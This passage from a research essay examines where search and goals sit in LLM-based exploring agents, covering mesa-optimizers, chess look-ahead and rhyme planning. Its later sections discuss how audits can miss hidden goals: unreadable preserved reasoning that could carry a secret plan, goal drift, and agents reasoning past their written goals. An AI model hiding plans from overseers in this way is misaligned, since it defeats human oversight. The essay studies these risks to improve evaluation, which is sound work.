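An agent that submits 90 correct records out of 100 and nothing else scores 180/190, or 0.95. On this measure, eight models at L2 scored from 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) to 0.000 (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B). The researchers also tested seven of the models with every combination of the old and new scaffolds and scoring methods. With the old scaffold, all seven tied under either scoring method, and differences appeared only when the researchers changed both. The two changes had a strong positive interaction, so changing only the scoring program would have suggested that it didn't matter.

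They conclude that a score supports a claim about a model's ability only if the model actually makes the decisions that the claim is about. Even then, the score may not support the claim. At L1, the models could choose between retrying and skipping, but none skipped in 120 episodes, so the test could not measure whether they chose well. The zeros at L2 are also ambiguous, because a weak model may have made bad decisions or may just have failed to copy out a long list of records.

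The scale is useful for exploring agents, but it doesn't predict how much a scaffold helps. Both of ARC Prize's harnesses leave the choice of moves entirely to the model and would count as roughly L2. Astra's scores at maximum effort still differ by 36 points between them, because a harness can help by keeping the model's reasoning without making decisions for it.

### What the shares leave out

In the Astra example, the Provider Adapter gets 48.7 of the 63.4 points, although it doesn't pick any moves. A component can therefore receive most of the credit without doing any searching.

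A part that does search can also receive almost no credit, either because another part compensates when it is removed or because every scaffold in the study uses the same search procedure. Detecting such a part requires randomizing its choices while no other part can compensate.

Goals are harder still, because all of these methods hold the goal fixed and measure how well the agent achieves it. If the prompt changes from "find the coin" to "find the key", an agent may search just as well as before and still score zero for coins. The opposite case is more worrying, because the agent that has learned to head for red things instead of doors scores perfectly as long as every door is red, and no way of dividing its score will reveal that it learned the wrong goal.

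The shares of credit are still useful for deciding what to improve, and a negative interaction can indicate that one part can take over from another. The search can therefore move from the scaffold to the model without any change in performance. If a new model no longer needs a hand-written rule for choosing where to explore, developers can delete the rule and keep the same score, but the choice is then made in the model's weights instead of in code that people can read.

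## What the findings mean for where optimization sits

Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of an optimizer is more useful than a benchmark score for locating the search in an agent, because it concerns the agent's internal algorithm. But they had single neural networks in mind, and most exploring agents combine a network with a program. How the definition applies to such an agent depends on where we draw the agent's boundary.

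### Three agents and one definition

Intelligent Go-Explore (IGE) is a hand-written loop in which GPT-4 proposes actions and judges the results. Voyager's loop adds a skill library that grows during the run. A trained explorer, such as a LaMer model, has learned through reinforcement learning to make use of several attempts at a task. Its scaffold mostly stores the notes the model writes.

| | IGE | Voyager | Trained explorer |
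|---|---|---|---|
| What generates candidates | GPT-4 proposes actions, and the code reloads the states they start from | GPT-4 proposes tasks and writes programs | The model proposes plans and actions |
| What evaluates them | GPT-4 picks promising states and discards others | GPT-4 judges each result, with the game's error messages as evidence | The model compares its attempts, with the game's responses as evidence |
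| Where the objective is | The task is in the prompt, and the standard for "interestingly new" is in the weights | The aim and tasks are in text, and the standard for "done" is in the weights | A short instruction is in the prompt, and the rest is in the weights |
| What selected the arrangement | People wrote the loop | People wrote the loop, and the run selects the programs | Reinforcement learning selected the way of exploring, and people wrote the storage |

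If we count only GPT-4 as the agent, IGE contains no obvious search. The model receives a numbered list of states and replies with a number. It might compare the states internally, or it might just write what a sensible person would. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on AI alignment, estimates that such imitation explains 99 percent of skilful output from language models. If we count only the code, the agent has nothing to search for, because the code can save and reload states but can't rank them. Together, the model and the code generate states, compare them with a goal and keep the promising ones, so the whole agent searches, even though people wrote the search procedure.

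IGE is not a mesa-optimizer, because its search loop did not come from training. Hubinger and colleagues call a design like this hard-coded optimization, meaning that people write the search and the learned part supplies only the objective. They suggested that this design might make mesa-optimizers less likely, since a network gains less from learning to search if the program around it already searches. That benefit requires training the network as part of the program, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before anyone used it in IGE.

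Their warning about such designs does apply to IGE. Even a network trained to predict the right objective may rank things wrongly in situations unlike those it was trained on, and GPT-4 was not specially trained to judge which states of a text game are worth keeping. It is also debatable whether IGE represents its objective explicitly, as the definition requires. The prompt describes the task, but no text or code specifies what makes one state better than another.

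Voyager's loop also selects programs by discarding failed drafts and storing programs that pass GPT-4's check. Most stored programs do their tasks reliably, such as smelting iron, because the loop selected them, not because they compare options. But a program can also be a planner, like the ones GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself during games of ARC-AGI-3. In that case one optimizer has produced another, much as training produces a mesa-optimizer. The planner is less worrying than a mesa-optimizer in a network's weights because people can read its objective in the code.

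A trained explorer comes closest to a mesa-optimizer, because reinforcement learning selected its way of exploring. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training should favour this. Suppose training can apply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still in the running, and the agent will face N situations that each need different behaviour. Training can tune the behaviour for every situation directly. Or it can spend f(x) bits on teaching the model to do x bits of search for itself in each situation. The best x maximizes

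(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and learning to do a 10-bit search uses 400 of them. With 10 situations, direct tuning provides 100 bits for each, while learning to search provides 60 + 10 = 70. With 100 situations, direct tuning provides 10 bits for each, and learning to search provides 6 + 10 = 16. The two are equal at 40 situations. So the more varied the training, the more it favours a model that searches, and researchers train explorers on many randomly generated games. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only a toy model.

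"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) also predicted that mesa-optimizers would be more likely in systems whose memory lasts from one episode to the next, because such systems have more time to compute. The paper called this kind of memory completely hypothetical, but LaMer now has something similar in its plain-text notes.

Whether a trained explorer meets the definition depends partly on whether we count its notes as part of the explorer. Suppose it lists three routes through a maze, writes down why two of them failed and takes the third. If we count the notes, the explorer appears to be running a search procedure it learned in training, but the network alone may have learned only a habit, such as going somewhere new after a failure.

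Behaviour alone may not settle such questions. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent that pursues button presses acts exactly like one that pursues light. Telling them apart requires disconnecting the lamp or looking inside the network.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally works much like IGE. A hand-written search tries out moves, while a network suggests moves to try and evaluates the resulting positions. The developers train the network to predict how often the search visited each move, so training transfers some of the search's results into the weights. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and tested whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself.

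They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, replaced its activity at one square in one layer with its activity from a slightly altered board, and measured how much this lowered the probability it gave to the right move.

The most informative square was the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Patching it in one layer had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50 to 13 percent. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the immediate move, the largest average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent.

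Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's activity. The probe identified the landing square of the following move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights.

The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one, which is look-ahead along a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which would be closer to search.

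Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question using 609 puzzles that have an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares in one line often made the network choose the other, so it evidently considers more than one line. Cruz also found traces of moves as far as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was hard to read. The results varied greatly with the type of position, and they leave open whether the network scores the lines on a common scale or two learned patterns simply compete.

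Even a working look-ahead may not determine which move the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer would have produced and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted the output towards safer moves. When the researchers steered the network to counteract this shift, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

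The network also has an output that estimates who will win. In 97 percent of the failed puzzles, that output rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move the network chose. So the network played the wrong move despite containing both a look-ahead and an estimate of success that favoured the right one. Someone who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the network's moves incorrectly.

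### Planned rhymes and tests of goal-directedness

Researchers have looked for something similar in language models by giving them the first line of a rhyming couplet. In 2025, Anthropic reported signs that its Haiku model planned the rhyme before writing the second line. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides this planning into two stages. In forward planning, at the end of the first line, the model represents the coming rhyme. In backward planning, it generates words that lead to that rhyme.

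The study tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It steered them towards a different rhyme by adding the average difference in activity between two sets of examples. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The circuits involved resembled those in Haiku.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less backward planning in the Qwen-3 models. Steering made the larger models use the new rhyme and changed the words before it. But when the researchers kept those words and stopped steering, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 percent of cases, so the changed words did not guarantee the new rhyme.

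Probes can also make planning look more common than it is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could use probes to read the coming rhyme from the models' activity at the line break in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and more clearly in larger models. They used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. Only Gemma-3-27B did, while the others kept drawing on the rhyme word in the first line as they wrote.

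Even where models do plan, these results are weak evidence that they search. A model can hold a target word and write towards it without drafting several lines and comparing them. In Demski's terms, that is closer to control than to selection.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures a model's goal-directedness from its behavior, defining it as the model's willingness to use the abilities it has. The paper estimates those abilities from smaller subtasks, then checks how fully the model uses them in a larger task. A model that could get an accurate estimate by taking many measurements, but takes only one, would score low even if it measures well. The test therefore separates effort from skill, but it doesn't show whether the model is searching or acting from habit, since a model with well-trained habits could also make full use of its abilities.

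*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes. In the tests, a language-model agent crossed a grid towards a goal, and the researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones. Its performance depended on the grid's difficulty and held up when they transformed the grid without making it harder. This is good evidence that the agent had not memorised a route, but a set of general habits could produce the same result. The researchers also note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents.

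### Goals in plain text

If reading goals from weights is this difficult, agents that keep their goals in text would help. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make this argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* about agents, such as Voyager, that store their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences.

They argue that such agents avoid two common failures of reinforcement learning. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the red brick over instead. In another, agents trained to open chests with scarce keys also learned to collect keys for their own sake. People can tell a language agent which brick goes on top and explain that keys are useful only for opening chests. They can also read the agent's plan before it acts.

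Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate of about 10 percent for the risk that humanity loses control of advanced AI and suffers an existential catastrophe. They suggest that language agents could reduce this to between 0.05 and 1.9 percent, depending on how much weight one gives their arguments. The figures are illustrative. Kirk-Giannini stresses in a reply to a critic that they exclude deliberate misuse.

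Seth Herd (2023), in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, makes a similar case and adds that developers are likely to build these agents anyway because they are useful, so making them safer this way may take little extra effort. Herd doesn't consider this approach a complete solution, because the model's text may not match its internal processing, its interpretation of a goal may drift as it learns, and the transcripts will quickly become too long for people to read.

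Exploring agents provide some support for the argument. A person can change what Voyager pursues by editing a sentence in the prompt, whereas researchers have to retrain Motif's agent to change what it pursues. Voyager's lists of completed and failed tasks also make some mistakes easy to spot, such as its attempts to craft a copper sword.

The main objection is that the aim is written in text, but the model's weights determine what satisfies it. People can read the phrase "interestingly new" without knowing which states GPT-4 will discard. With Motif, two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced agents that behaved quite differently. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, add that language-model agents inherit the faults of their underlying models, including invented facts and vulnerability to prompts that bypass their safeguards.

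Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that nobody can read the processes that produce a plan, but reply that the same is true of people, whose behaviour we explain by their reasons rather than their neurons. That is fair, but it relies on models interpreting goals roughly as people do. Herd later gave a reason to doubt this in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover* (2025): a kind child usually becomes a kind adult partly because of brain mechanisms that support empathy, which language models don't have.

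The same essay describes how an agent might reason its way past its written goal. After finishing a subtask, the agent asks why it was doing that subtask and finds the user's request. It could then ask why it follows the user's requests. No file contains the answer, because the model's top-level goals are implicit in its weights. *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents*, also by Herd, lists pretraining, later training, the model's own reasoning and continued learning among the possible sources. One reader replied that looking for goals in the written reasoning often fails, especially after reinforcement learning, because the model does so much implicitly.

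It is no longer safe to assume that nobody tells a model its replies drive an agent. This assumption is why Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a model with secret goals of its own would have trouble pursuing them. IGE's prompt, however, told GPT-4 that it would be exploring in the style of Go-Explore, and the official ARC-AGI-3 prompt told models that their replies would carry over to the next turn. A trained explorer has also practised steering an agent, with rewards for doing it well.

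One suggested safeguard is to have another model check every plan. Another is to let the agent act only if ten copies of its model agree. Both would catch occasional errors, but ten copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to misread a goal in the same way.

### The agent as one optimizing system

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. This definition avoids the question of which part does the optimizing. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the right answer. Another example is a construction crew together with its building site. If somebody knocks down a wall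 overnight, the crew rebuilds it.

This fits IGE well, because neither GPT-4 nor the archive would reliably reach the goal alone. Flint measures a system's robustness by the kinds and sizes of disturbance it can withstand, so a researcher could test an exploring agent by deleting half the archive or moving the agent to another room, then checking whether it still reaches the coin.

Flint also asks how small a change would give the system a different target. With IGE, changing "coin" to "key" in the prompt might be enough, but an agent trained with Motif has no such prompt to change. If a trained explorer kept looking for coins after the prompt changed, that would be strong evidence that its weights contained a goal separate from the prompt.

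A third measure is how cleanly the system divides into an optimizer and the thing it acts on. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves, but a growing tree has no such clear division. IGE is in between, because its archive is a result of the search but also determines where the search can go next.

The drawback of Flint's definition is its breadth. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as an optimizing system, although it does not compare options. Flint's tests can therefore show how hard it would be to divert an agent from its target, but not whether the agent has learned to search. If the agent is heading for the wrong target, whoever fixes it still needs to know whether to edit the prompt, clear the archive or retrain the model.

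### What an audit can miss

Testing a model without a good scaffold may greatly underestimate its abilities. GPT-4o alone never found the coin in Coin Collector, but usually found it inside IGE. A test of the model alone also misses anything the agent has stored, such as a faulty program or a wrong conclusion in its notes.

Reading the archive has the opposite problem, because it contains what the agent kept but not what it rejected or why. On one BabyAI task, GPT-4's filter left out most of the states. A log of the rejected states would be easy to keep and would at least show which states the model filters out as uninteresting. An agent's notes may also be a poor guide to its next action, as with the LaMer model whose reflection contradicted itself.

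Replacing one part of an agent leaves different things behind in each case:

| | New model, old store | Old model, empty store |
|---|---|---|
| IGE | The saved states remain, but the new model may judge them differently | GPT-4 fills a new archive by the same standards |
| Voyager | The programs and task lists remain, including any mistakes | GPT-4's general knowledge of Minecraft remains, but not what it learned in this world |
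| Trained explorer | The notes remain, but the new model may use them less well | The habit of exploring remains |

Some evidence supports the middle column. AutoGPT succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts at new tasks with Voyager's programs and in none without them. Models with ordinary training did worse than LaMer's own models even when they had LaMer's kind of memory. So replacing the model leaves any bad instructions in the store, and bad preferences in the weights remain after the store is cleared. In a third case, Motif, the finished agent plays without Llama 2, so replacing Llama 2 at that stage would change nothing.

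One inspection at the start may not be enough either. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that even a well-specified goal can shift gradually when an agent runs for a long time without supervision, and that the changes in behaviour may be subtle. An evaluator could repeat the same tests during the run, with the agent's current memory in place.

Hidden reasoning makes it harder to tell where optimization sits. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that a model could pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where it "would not be secret". This assumes that people can read everything that lasts from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter for ARC-AGI-3 preserves reasoning that outsiders can't read, so a plan could persist there without appearing in the agent's notes. There is no evidence that this has happened, but their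 argument no longer rules it out.

Developers also have a strong reason to preserve that reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with it than with only its notes. Outside evaluators could ask for access to the reasoning, or run the agent with and without it and compare the choices as well as the scores. If the agent pursues different goals in the two runs, the reasoning probably affects which goals it chooses, though the comparison won't reveal what the reasoning contains. Probing and patching might reveal more, but they require access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.
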